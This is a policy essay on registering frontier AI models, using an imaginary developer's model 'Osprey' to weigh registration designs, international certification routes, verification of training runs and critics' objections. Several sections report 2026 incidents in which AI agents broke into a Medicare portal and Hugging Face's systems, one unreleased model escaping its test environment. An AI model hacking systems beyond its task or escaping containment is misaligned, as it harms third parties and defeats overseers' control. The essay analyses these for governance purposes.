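Larkfield's figures can be off by up to 10% for parameters and computation, and by up to 5% for the amount of data. It doesn't have to say where its data centres are, because a leaked list would help saboteurs, or where its training data came from, because developers guard that information closely. It has to check the entry twice a year. If it retrains Osprey soon after launch, it only has to report the new version's name, unless that version exceeds the old one by a set margin, such as 20%, in size, computation, data or dangerous abilities.

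Suppose someone uses Osprey to break into a water company's control system. The police seize the intruder's laptop, find Osprey's name in its files and call the registrar.

The official on duty opens the entry and immediately knows who made Osprey and which number to call at night. The entry also shows that the model runs mostly through Larkfield's online service, so Larkfield can cut off the intruder. She can see that Larkfield knew before launch that Osprey had some ability to break into networks. Larkfield had also reported a system for suspending accounts that attack networks, so she can ask why it failed.

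If the law gives her the power, she can reach most of Osprey's users with one telephone call and one change to a database. She calls Larkfield to order it to withdraw Osprey, and changes the model's status on the register. Larkfield shuts down the online service. Businesses that have built products on Osprey look it up, find it is no longer registered, and have to stop using it.

But the hospital group that runs its own copy may not hear about the order. The official knows that Larkfield sells copies but not who bought them, because McKernon and colleagues make the field for major clients optional. Under the Oxford wording, the hospital group would have its own entry. The official also can't see what the intruder typed, or whether Larkfield noticed the attack and kept quiet. She can't judge whether Larkfield's tests were any good, since Larkfield wrote the entry itself and no auditor has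 checked it. If the police had found no name on the laptop, she could at most have listed the models capable of the attack.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, governments had to deal with real incidents of roughly this kind, though without a human intruder. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves (for instance by browsing websites and running code), broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. One of the best documented cases concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

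Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days later. The total delay was about 92 days: up to 54 before OpenAI knew, at least 29 more before it told the Australian government, and nine within the government.

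Whether this model would have been registered depends on the register's design. OpenAI had not released it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so under McKernon and colleagues' rules it would have had no entry. The Oxford wording covers the creation of a model and the Beijing wording covers training runs, so either would probably have required an entry for it if it was above the threshold. But OpenAI is an American company, so the entry would most likely have been in an American register. Australian officials would have seen the entry only if the Americans had shared it.

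Even a complete registry entry would have helped little in the first 54 days, because OpenAI hadn't noticed the break-in. It found the incident later while reviewing billions of agent runs. The Australian government hadn't noticed either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

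Monitoring seems to have worked better. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI was watching its models in real time during tests, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let it alert the New South Wales government to another break-in within 48 hours. An official who had a register entry might have asked about such monitoring earlier, but the monitoring field that McKernon and colleagues recommend covers only models already in public use.

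For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the break-in but wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. A legal deadline for reporting incidents would have dealt with this delay directly, but a register that developers update twice a year would not, because the next update could be almost six months away and OpenAI's email came sooner than that. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

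Registration might well have shortened the last nine days. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for security tips from the public, and staff found it almost 36 hours later. If Australia had kept a register with OpenAI on it, the company would probably have had a named official to contact. McKernon and colleagues count this channel among a register's benefits. The benefit is modest, though, and a well-publicised emergency number for AI companies could provide most of it.

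In the other major case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to notice the attack. It announced in July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI said the following week that its own models were responsible: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one, both running with reduced safeguards in a test of their hacking abilities. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. OpenAI later described the unreleased model as the main driver of the attack, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

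A register of released models would have listed GPT-5.6 Sol but missed the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack. If the register had included unreleased models, officials who read Hugging Face's announcement could have looked up which developers had models capable of such an attack and phoned them, which might have saved a few days.

Registration could have been more useful before the break-ins than after them. An entry for the unreleased model might have shown that it had advanced hacking skills and that OpenAI planned to test it with its safeguards lowered. Officials could then have asked how OpenAI would confine it and whether it had any route to the internet. The Oxford signatories wanted this kind of visibility into "emerging risks". None of the fields that McKernon and colleagues recommend covers what a model does inside the company, but a government could easily add one.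 Bengio and colleagues had already criticised rules under which companies merely report test results shortly before deployment, and wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of a model's development.

Such entries would be a tempting target for people and perhaps for AI agents. MeriTalk cites press reports that OpenAI's agents also affected the US Department of Commerce, one of the departments Hadfield and colleagues had suggested to house the American register.

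The lever argument has less evidence from 2026, and the reports conflict. The Czech site natoaktual.cz, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the Trump administration temporarily restricted OpenAI and Anthropic to keep America's adversaries from misusing their technology. Business Standard reports that Washington considered limiting foreign access to two Anthropic models but held off once the company added safeguards. In both accounts, American officials could put pressure on the leading developers without a register. They already knew who these companies were, and had spent weeks discussing OpenAI's latest models with the company before their wide release. A register would help them more with a developer they didn't know about, or with copies of a model that its maker no longer controlled.

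## How registration at home was meant to lead to agreement between states

A national register would usually not cover a model trained abroad, such as the OpenAI model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. In Beijing and again in Venice, the IDAIS signatories therefore treated registration at home as an early step towards agreement between governments, though they described a different route each time.

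### The two routes

The Beijing route relies on trade. IDAIS published it as part of a roadmap for enforcing the red lines, and it has four steps:

1. Each country registers its most advanced models and training runs.
2. Its regulators adopt requirements, aligned with those of other countries, that stop developers from crossing the red lines.
3. An international audit determines whether the country's regulations meet the global standard.
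4. Countries that pass the audit have access to global markets, and countries that fail it don't.

The auditors would judge the country's regulations rather than its companies. Larkfield, the imaginary developer of Osprey, could take every precaution and still lose its foreign customers because its government's rules were too weak. Larkfield would then have a good reason to want stricter rules at home.

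The signatories had in mind a global standard about the red lines. They did not say who would carry out the audit or whether a country also needed a good register to pass. An auditor would probably ask to see one anyway, since a regulator with no list of models would struggle to show that it has applied its rules to all of them.

The Venice route instead starts with a national authority for AI safety in each state. These authorities would meet in an international body, where they would commit to registration, disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans, and draw up a joint plan for severe incidents. The body would also help countries develop and audit their safety regulations. Market access could be used for enforcement, but only later. Finally, once the technology existed, states could verify each other's declarations of large training runs.

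The Venice route is easier to start. A register and an emergency plan are of some use to a government even if no other country follows, whereas the Beijing route needs an agreed standard, an auditor and a group of countries willing to restrict trade before it has any effect. In Venice, IDAIS also asked states to "carve out" AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. But the Venice route puts little pressure on a reluctant government to move from one stage to the next.

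### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) set out a very similar route to the Beijing statement's seven months before the Beijing meeting. Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, later signed that statement and subsequent ones. The paper therefore likely had some influence on the statement, although the statement cites no sources.

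Trager and colleagues call their scheme jurisdictional certification, where a jurisdiction is a territory under one set of laws, usually a country. States would set up an International AI Organization to agree minimum standards for how countries oversee civilian AI. Each government would write those standards into its own law and enforce them on its own developers. The organization would then examine each country's system of oversight and decide whether to certify it, but it would not certify individual developers.

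The organization's member states, rather than the organization itself, would impose penalties. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might have to adopt both trade rules to be certified. Otherwise a government could get certified and still buy cheaply from uncertified countries. With this condition, each new member would also shrink the market open to outsiders, so staying out would become more expensive as the scheme grows.

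Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national aviation authorities, not airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's authority doesn't meet those standards, that country's airlines can't add new flights to the United States. Trager and colleagues draw on this model, the International Maritime Organization, and the Financial Action Task Force. The Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere then treat business from those countries with more suspicion.

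The design has advantages for governments that distrust each other. Foreign inspectors would deal mostly with regulators, so companies would have to reveal fewer secrets to them. Countries could also regulate in their own way as long as the results met the standard.

Its trade rules look harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A plane has to land somewhere, and officials can turn it away. A government could also block Larkfield's online service fairly easily. But if engineers in an uncertified country use Osprey to design a car's brakes, a customs officer can't tell that from looking at the car. And an open-weight model crosses borders as a download, so there is no shipment to stop.

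The scheme doesn't cover military AI, as the word "civilian" in the title indicates. A state could therefore meet every standard for its companies and still train a more dangerous model in a military laboratory. Excluding military AI makes agreement easier, but it also leaves out some of the systems that a rival would most want to know about.

### When honesty pays: Arland and Boravia

Suppose Larkfield is in Arland, and a rival country, Boravia, has its own frontier developer. Each country is about to host one large training run. Each government can declare its run to the other or hide it.

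In this example, seeing the other side's run is worth $10 billion to a government, because one that knows what its rival is building can prepare for accidents and has less reason to rush its own developers because of a rumour. Declaring its own run costs it $4 billion, because the rival learns how far the country's developers have got and the rival's spies learn where to look. The numbers are invented, and real governments could not measure these things so neatly. In each cell below, Arland's result comes first.

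| | Boravia declares | Boravia hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Arland declares** | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| **Arland hides** | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Boravia does, Arland is better off by 4 if it hides. Boravia can reason the same way, so both hide and get nothing, although each would have got 6 if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Market access is supposed to change the sums. Let *M* be what Arland would lose if other countries shut it out of their markets. Let *p* be the probability that a hidden run comes to light, and *q* the probability that the other countries then carry out their threat. Hiding still saves Arland 4, but it now has an expected cost, so honesty pays only if

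*p* × *q* × *M* > 4.

If Arland would lose 20 from exclusion, half of all hidden runs are discovered, and the threat is 80% likely to be carried out, then the expected loss from hiding a run is 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8, and Arland should declare the run. If only one hidden run in ten is discovered, the expected loss falls to 1.6, and Arland should hide it.

Suppose Boravia has such a large home market that exclusion would cost it only 5. With the same 80% threat, even certain detection would make the expected cost of hiding 4, which equals what Boravia saves by hiding. Better inspectors therefore can't make hiding more costly than declaring, so other countries would have to find a bigger penalty or make declaring less costly.

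False accusations also weaken the incentive, because honesty no longer fully protects Arland. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest Arland with probability *f*, the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *q* × *M* > 4. With the figures from the first case, a false-alarm rate of 30% lowers the left side to 3.2, which is too low to deter Arland from hiding.

The two countries might manage without trade penalties if they expect to deal with each other for years, though this version also depends on detecting hidden runs. Boravia could respond to a hidden run by suspending the exchange of declarations, and Arland would then lose the 6 a year that mutual honesty was worth. If half of all hidden runs are detected, Arland loses 6 on average from a two-year suspension, more than the 4 it saved by hiding the run. If one in ten is detected, the suspension would have to last seven years to outweigh that saving.

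Arland incurs the cost of 4 only when it tells Boravia. It can keep a register for its own officials while bearing little of that cost, and it gains something from knowing what Larkfield is doing. This should make the first step in both routes easier, but they may stall there, since a government can keep a register for its own benefit without sharing the information with its rival.

### Where the routes can break

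Neither route requires governments to show each other their registers, and recent relations between the United States and China suggest they would be reluctant to. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The agencies alleged that the companies used distillation, which means training one model on another's output, and that the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. If American officials believe the accusation, they will not want to send Beijing a register entry that describes a model's design.

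Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has proposed "selective sharing", in which the two governments would start with limited, less sensitive information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thinks they could build from there without first negotiating what each must disclose. This is a sensible approach, although it postpones the declarations that the Venice signatories eventually wanted.

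Different thresholds could cause trouble even between honest governments. If Arland registers runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and Boravia only those above 10²⁶, Arland has to declare Osprey, at 3.5 × 10²⁵, while Boravia does not have to declare a run of the same size. Politicians in Arland might well call that cheating. The signatories in Venice wanted countries to make their rules for safety cases comparable and to recognise each other's, but they did not ask for the same with registers. One common threshold for declarations would probably be enough, with each country free to set a lower one at home.

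A more serious practical problem with market exclusion is that the largest powers already restrict trade in AI technology for other reasons. To keep its lead, the US government limits China's access to advanced chips. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can get under an approved licence. The US Commerce Department has also added restrictions on advanced chips in data centres abroad, where Chinese organisations rent computing capacity.

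A country that can't buy the best chips has less to lose by failing an audit. Market access would reward good regulation in China only if the United States were willing to sell China more chips after it passed, and American policy suggests that it isn't. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s as it tries to build its own chip industry, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China's industry catches up, *M* falls further.

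Exclusion also hurts the countries that impose it, which makes the threat less believable. In November 2026, after Washington had tightened its restrictions again, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. American industry needs these minerals. Small countries that depend on foreign markets might accept an international audit to keep access to them, but a country that can retaliate like this is much harder to force.

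The last weakness is that declarations don't reveal undeclared training runs. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting declared sites but discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it, so that they can also look for undeclared activities.

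A training run can be missing from a government's declaration even if the government isn't trying to hide it. If a Boravian company rents chips in a third country, Boravia may consider the run the third country's responsibility, and the third country may have no register. A company may also hide a run from its own government, which then unknowingly makes a false declaration.

### Checking a declaration

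The signatories proposed research into verification to address these doubts. In Venice they asked governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for it through a set of global funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. States would first use the new methods at home, to check a developer's test results and whether it had put its promised safeguards in place, and might later use them to check on each other.

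IDAIS listed three kinds of method: independent auditors who can examine a developer's records, software that can keep an audit trail (a log of what a system did), and hardware mechanisms built into AI chips.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, describes how the hardware method might detect a hidden training run. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about each declared run to prove that it had produced those snapshots. An inspector could then check a sample of chips for snapshots that no declared run explains. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so nobody could collect a large number of them in secret.

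The inspector wouldn't need to check many chips. Suppose that Arland owns 100,000 chips and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run as large as Osprey's. If the inspector picks 30 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one from the secret run is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

In the two-state example, that would raise *p* far above what Arland needs to make honesty worthwhile. But the calculation assumes that nobody has tampered with the snapshots and that all 100,000 chips are on the inspector's list. If the secret run uses chips in an unlisted building, this method has no chance of catching it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions allegations that people have smuggled top-end AI chips, so compiling an accurate list may be the hardest part.

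Verification could also reduce Arland's loss of 4 from declaring Osprey. The Venice signatories wanted methods that protect privacy, which could let Arland prove that a run was of a certain size and had passed certain tests without revealing Osprey's design. They did not claim that such methods were ready, and they left verification between states to "the future". The last step of the Venice route therefore depends on technology that someone still has to develop and that both rivals would have to trust.

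### What states have agreed together

Governments have held a series of AI summits since the Oxford meeting, but none of the early agreements required anyone to register models or declare training runs. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. One of them was Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier. The companies made these promises to the public voluntarily, and no public authority was responsible for recording them.

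Paris hosted the next summit in February 2025. China signed the declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to. The organisers in Paris and, a year later, in New Delhi gave more attention to investment and economic development than the British hosts had.

The summits led to something like the meetings of safety authorities that the Venice signatories had proposed. An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and seven other members. The members agreed to work together on research and testing. The network could not require anyone to set up a register, and China was not a member.

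The United Nations has a wider membership and even less power over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments and others can discuss it. The Dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI and gave neither the job of auditing countries or imposing penalties. Participants could propose a common standard in Geneva, but states would have to negotiate it as a separate agreement.

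China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an international body called the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, a few days after the IDAIS signatories had met there. The Chinese government suggested Shanghai for its headquarters and presented the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology. The Beijing signatories had also wanted institutions that would share the benefits of AI broadly, but those institutions needed ways to enforce the red lines as well. An organisation without an audit or a condition on trade would lack the main parts of the signatories' route to international agreement.

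All of these are parallel measures. The declaration by Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries in September 2026 came closer to the Venice text than any of them, but the United States and China did not join it.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two countries missing from that declaration set up a smaller arrangement between themselves in the same month. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed an official AI dialogue but had not formalised it. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

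The Chinese commerce ministry counts these September talks as the first AI dialogue between China and the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations. This is an odd setting given that the Venice signatories wanted specialised safety authorities to meet. Bessent and He can bargain over tariffs and minerals, which might one day help with conditions on market access, but they are less able to compare tests of a model's hacking skills unless they bring people with that expertise.

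During Xi's visit to Washington a few days later, the presidents agreed to establish the dialogue formally and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Neither government's description of the agreement, as these outlets and The Straits Times report it, includes registration or declarations of training runs.

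The incident channel resembles part of the Venice package, whose signatories wanted authorities to commit to incident reporting. It also avoids the main difficulty in the two-state example, because Arland reveals much less by reporting that an agent has escaped than by reporting every large run before anything has gone wrong. Arland may also badly want Boravia to know that the agent's attack was an accident. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism can start without strategic trust and requires only an acceptance that both sides are vulnerable.

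Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered what would happen if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, or the reverse. He argued that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A channel would help, but it might help more if the Chinese official who answered could check a name against an existing declaration.

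A channel is also useful only if someone answers. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, officials in Washington could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In comments quoted by The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked what counts as an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent and a market crash might all qualify. Without a definition, each government can decide that a case that embarrasses it does not qualify.

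In a speech on 10 November, before the presidents met again, Bessent spoke of using the talks to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. The speech was covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release. A detailed comparison would help prepare for the aligned requirements in the Beijing route, since regulators can't apply the same standard if they measure different things.

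Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account includes a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have safeguards, at least minimal ones. When asked what these would involve, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian article relaying a Reuters report.

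Bessent later added that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The leaders were thus willing to agree on a principle in an area that Trager and colleagues had considered too sensitive to include, but they did not take on any duty to show that they were keeping to it, and the signatories' routes depend on that kind of duty.

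The prospects for a binding agreement look poor for now. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which seems to rule out an international audit of American law. The Straits Times reports that Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in American negotiations with China, also rejected arms control as a framework at this stage, partly because negotiators lack the data they would need. He preferred to start with standards, principles and guidelines.

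If anything, Lewis's point about data supports the first step in both routes. Negotiators can't sensibly discuss a limit on large training runs if neither government knows how many take place on its own territory. National registers would give each government that figure, even if the two governments shared nothing with each other.

The official dialogue promised for November had not yet taken place when the presidents left Shenzhen. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and that officials were working out the agenda and the list of participants. The article does not show that the meeting took place. The published plans mention testing, human control and the incident channel, but not registers or declarations of training runs. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according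 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

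## Why critics oppose registration or think it too weak

Some critics oppose registration because they think it would burden open research, entrench the largest companies, and give governments information that they would lose or abuse. Others think registration is far too weak, because a government can have a complete record of a dangerous model without having stopped anyone from building it.

The best-known critics on the openness side weren't responding to IDAIS. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) attacked a proposal to license frontier models three months before the Oxford statement. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* came out the same day as the Oxford statement and mentions neither IDAIS nor registration. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came closer to responding to IDAIS. In a post reproduced on the forum page *Regulate Us!*, he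 accuses "Geoff, and Yoshua" of "giving ammunition" to people who want to ban open AI research, and also names "Stuart". He evidently means Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but he was criticising their public warnings in general. Applying these objections to registration therefore takes some inference, and they fit some versions of it better than others.

### Ten thousand copies of Osprey

Suppose Larkfield publishes Osprey's parameters instead of selling copies, and 10,000 people download and run the model. Of these, 200 fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on extra text, perhaps to improve its Welsh or its knowledge of tax law. They publish their versions, which get 50 downloads each. Twenty of these versions end up in apps with 5,000 users each.

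| Who | Number | Under Oxford's wording | Under Beijing's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 1 | Registers the model | Registers the model and the training run |
| People who run Osprey | 10,000 | Each registers a copy | No duty |
| People who fine-tune it | 200 | Each also registers a derivative | Depends on how the law applies the threshold |
| People who run a fine-tuned version | 10,000 | Each registers a copy | No duty |
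| App users | 100,000 | Each registers, if "use" includes them | No duty |

For a single model, the Oxford register would have 20,201 entries (1 + 10,000 + 200 + 10,000), even without counting the app users, while the Beijing register might have two.

The fine-tuners are the hard case under Beijing's wording. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, and Osprey has 200 billion active parameters. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens therefore takes about

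6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP,

which is less than one eighty-thousandth of the 10²⁵ threshold. If the law counts only the new computation, none of the 200 has to register. If it also counts the computation that went into the original Osprey, all of them do.

A register on the Oxford scale would be very hard to run. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that Hugging Face hosted more than 120,000 models in late 2023. Even if only a small share of them needed an entry, officials could be overwhelmed and miss both errors and the models that matter most. Someone who fine-tunes Osprey over a weekend probably won't comply either, since even organisations that run drug trials often break reporting rules. American sponsors must report their trial results to a federal database, and a late report can cost them thousands of dollars a day. Yet a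 study of a sample of trials found that almost 55% broke the rules, and officials have been reluctant to punish anyone.

Five weeks after the Oxford statement, Russell (2023) proposed an answer in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, telling a US Senate forum that open-source copies "must be self-registering" and must contain code that lets a regulator shut them down. Self-registration would eliminate the paperwork. But he warned that it is "trivially easy" to remove the guardrails from open-source models, and anyone who can do that can presumably remove the registration code too. He mentioned a hardware-based proposal for blocking unsafe systems, and self-registration probably can't work without something like it.

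The other answer is to stop trying to register every copy, as the Beijing wording does. McKernon and colleagues, whose co-author Hadfield had signed the Oxford statement, also take this approach. They would let related versions share an entry, much as American regulators let different strengths of the same drug share one. (OpenAI's GPT-3 started as eight models and had grown to at least fifty.) They also consider prosecuting every private user of an unregistered model a poor use of public money. This approach is far more practical, but officials couldn't find the 20,000 machines running Osprey or its descendants if it crossed a red line. Judging by these numbers, the objection seems to me to rule out the Oxford wording if taken literally, but to be a mostly minor problem for Beijing's.

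Many critics also think that discouraging open models makes everyone less safe. The Mozilla statement, which has more than 1,800 signatures, argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer because independent researchers can study the models and new companies can enter the field. Two of its signatories work at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. In March 2024, the month of the Beijing meeting, Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged the US government to use "great caution" in regulating the publication of open models. Guha and colleagues write that much of what is known about large models comes from open research. If registration slowed that research, governments could know less about these models.

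This is a good reason to exempt researchers and hobbyists, but a weaker one to exempt Larkfield. One aim of the Mozilla statement is to help regulators "adopt tools to monitor large scale AI systems", and a register of the largest models could be such a tool. Tim O'Reilly signed the statement three months after co-writing the Carnegie article calling for national registers, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

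### From a register to a licence

LeCun thought the leading AI companies wanted rules because rules would protect them from competition. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that he accused them of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends its regulator to its own advantage. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI. His employer, Meta, had its own interest in the matter because its strategy at the time relied on open models.

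Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore allow the public only a restricted service, such as a chat window, while the company keeps the full model. Its staff can retrain the model, study it and use it to build a better one, so the company's lead grows. Anyone else who wants that power has to steal a model or spend perhaps $100 million training one. Howard thinks a board with the final say over who may build such models could become the most powerful group in the world.

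A register doesn't give anyone that final say, so this argument applies only if registration leads to licensing. Guha and colleagues think the two are easy to confuse. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" a pesticide only after weighing its costs and benefits, which makes the registration a licence. Guha and colleagues also warn that lawmakers tend to combine registration with harsher measures, and that onerous requirements would concentrate development in large organisations.

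Critics who expect a register to lead to stronger controls can point to statements by its supporters. McKernon and colleagues reply that their register is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, restricted access to powerful models and compulsory off switches among the measures it could make possible later. Other supporters are more open about wanting such controls. Haggstrom (2023) quotes an argument for registering large data centres and training runs as groundwork for the power to restrict training.

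The cost of registration is a weaker objection, because a company that spends $100 million on a training run can afford to register it. Bengio, who had backed an open letter calling for a slowdown, stressed in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that the letter was about systems larger than GPT-4, "not AI at large". Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argues that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and notes that even some challengers to the big companies wanted governments to step in. Howard's argument is stronger against the Oxford demand that developers satisfy regulators about safety, which would give officials the power to refuse.

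### What a spy would find

McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a register could expose trade secrets, help reckless developers build powerful models, and encourage companies to race each other. A spy who read Larkfield's entry for Osprey would learn the model's size, general design and amount of training data, which could save a competitor some expensive experiments. The entry doesn't contain the parameters, so the spy couldn't run the model, but the test results show that Osprey is good enough at hacking to be worth stealing, and the security field describes how Larkfield protects it.

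Larkfield already holds all this information, and a spy could try to get it there. The register gives spies a second place to attack, which also holds every other developer's entry. Governments don't always protect such collections well. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people.

Supporters would limit the damage by collecting less. Hadfield and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), called for a system "tailored to protect intellectual property", and McKernon and colleagues leave the locations of data centres out of theirs. A government could go further by having inspectors read the security plans and full test results at Larkfield's offices and keep only a summary. Officials would then have less information available in an emergency, but they would still know whom to call. The security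 audits in the Oxford statement could also make the models themselves harder to steal.

### Who decides what is dangerous

A government that can withdraw a model for being dangerous might also withdraw one for being politically inconvenient. China's algorithm registry is a precedent for linking registers to speech. McKernon and colleagues describe it as designed mainly to manage the effects of generative AI on public opinion.

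Howard and LeCun worry at least as much about companies. Howard argues that whoever controls a secret model that people rely on for information can shape what they believe and censor what they read. He cites the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that a handful of developers would set the limits of acceptable speech. In a thread quoted by Futurism, LeCun argued that only open platforms can reflect all of human knowledge and culture. People can get around both corporate and government censors by running open-weight models on their own machines, but the Oxford wording would put those people on a government list.

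The Beijing clause on registration offers levers against "dangerous models" without limiting the term to models that cross one of the statement's five red lines. The Oxford statement lists "compelling misinformation" among the risks of current systems. Russell's examples of unacceptable behaviour in his Senate statement include defaming real people and revealing classified information, and a government could use either charge against a model that helps journalists. The later Beijing red lines include neither example, and none of them concerns opinions. The registry entry recommended by McKernon and colleagues also does not require a record of what users write. A law could reduce the danger by allowing models to be withdrawn only for crossing specific red lines and by letting developers appeal to a court. The statements include no such protections, which would do little in a country without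 independent courts.

### Licensing, or a halt

Critics who fear a catastrophe object that Larkfield can fill in the registration form correctly and carry on. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants governments to issue three kinds of licence instead. A developer would need the first before starting any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to present a detailed plan for reducing the risks. Larkfield would therefore need permission before it began training Osprey. The group's British proposal would also ban certain abilities, including unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement, which closely resemble the first of the Beijing red lines.

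The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports their case. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident to European regulators, but by then its models had escaped their test environment. Even a register that covered unreleased models could only have alerted officials. A licensing authority could have refused to let OpenAI run the test with reduced safeguards, although it might well have approved it.

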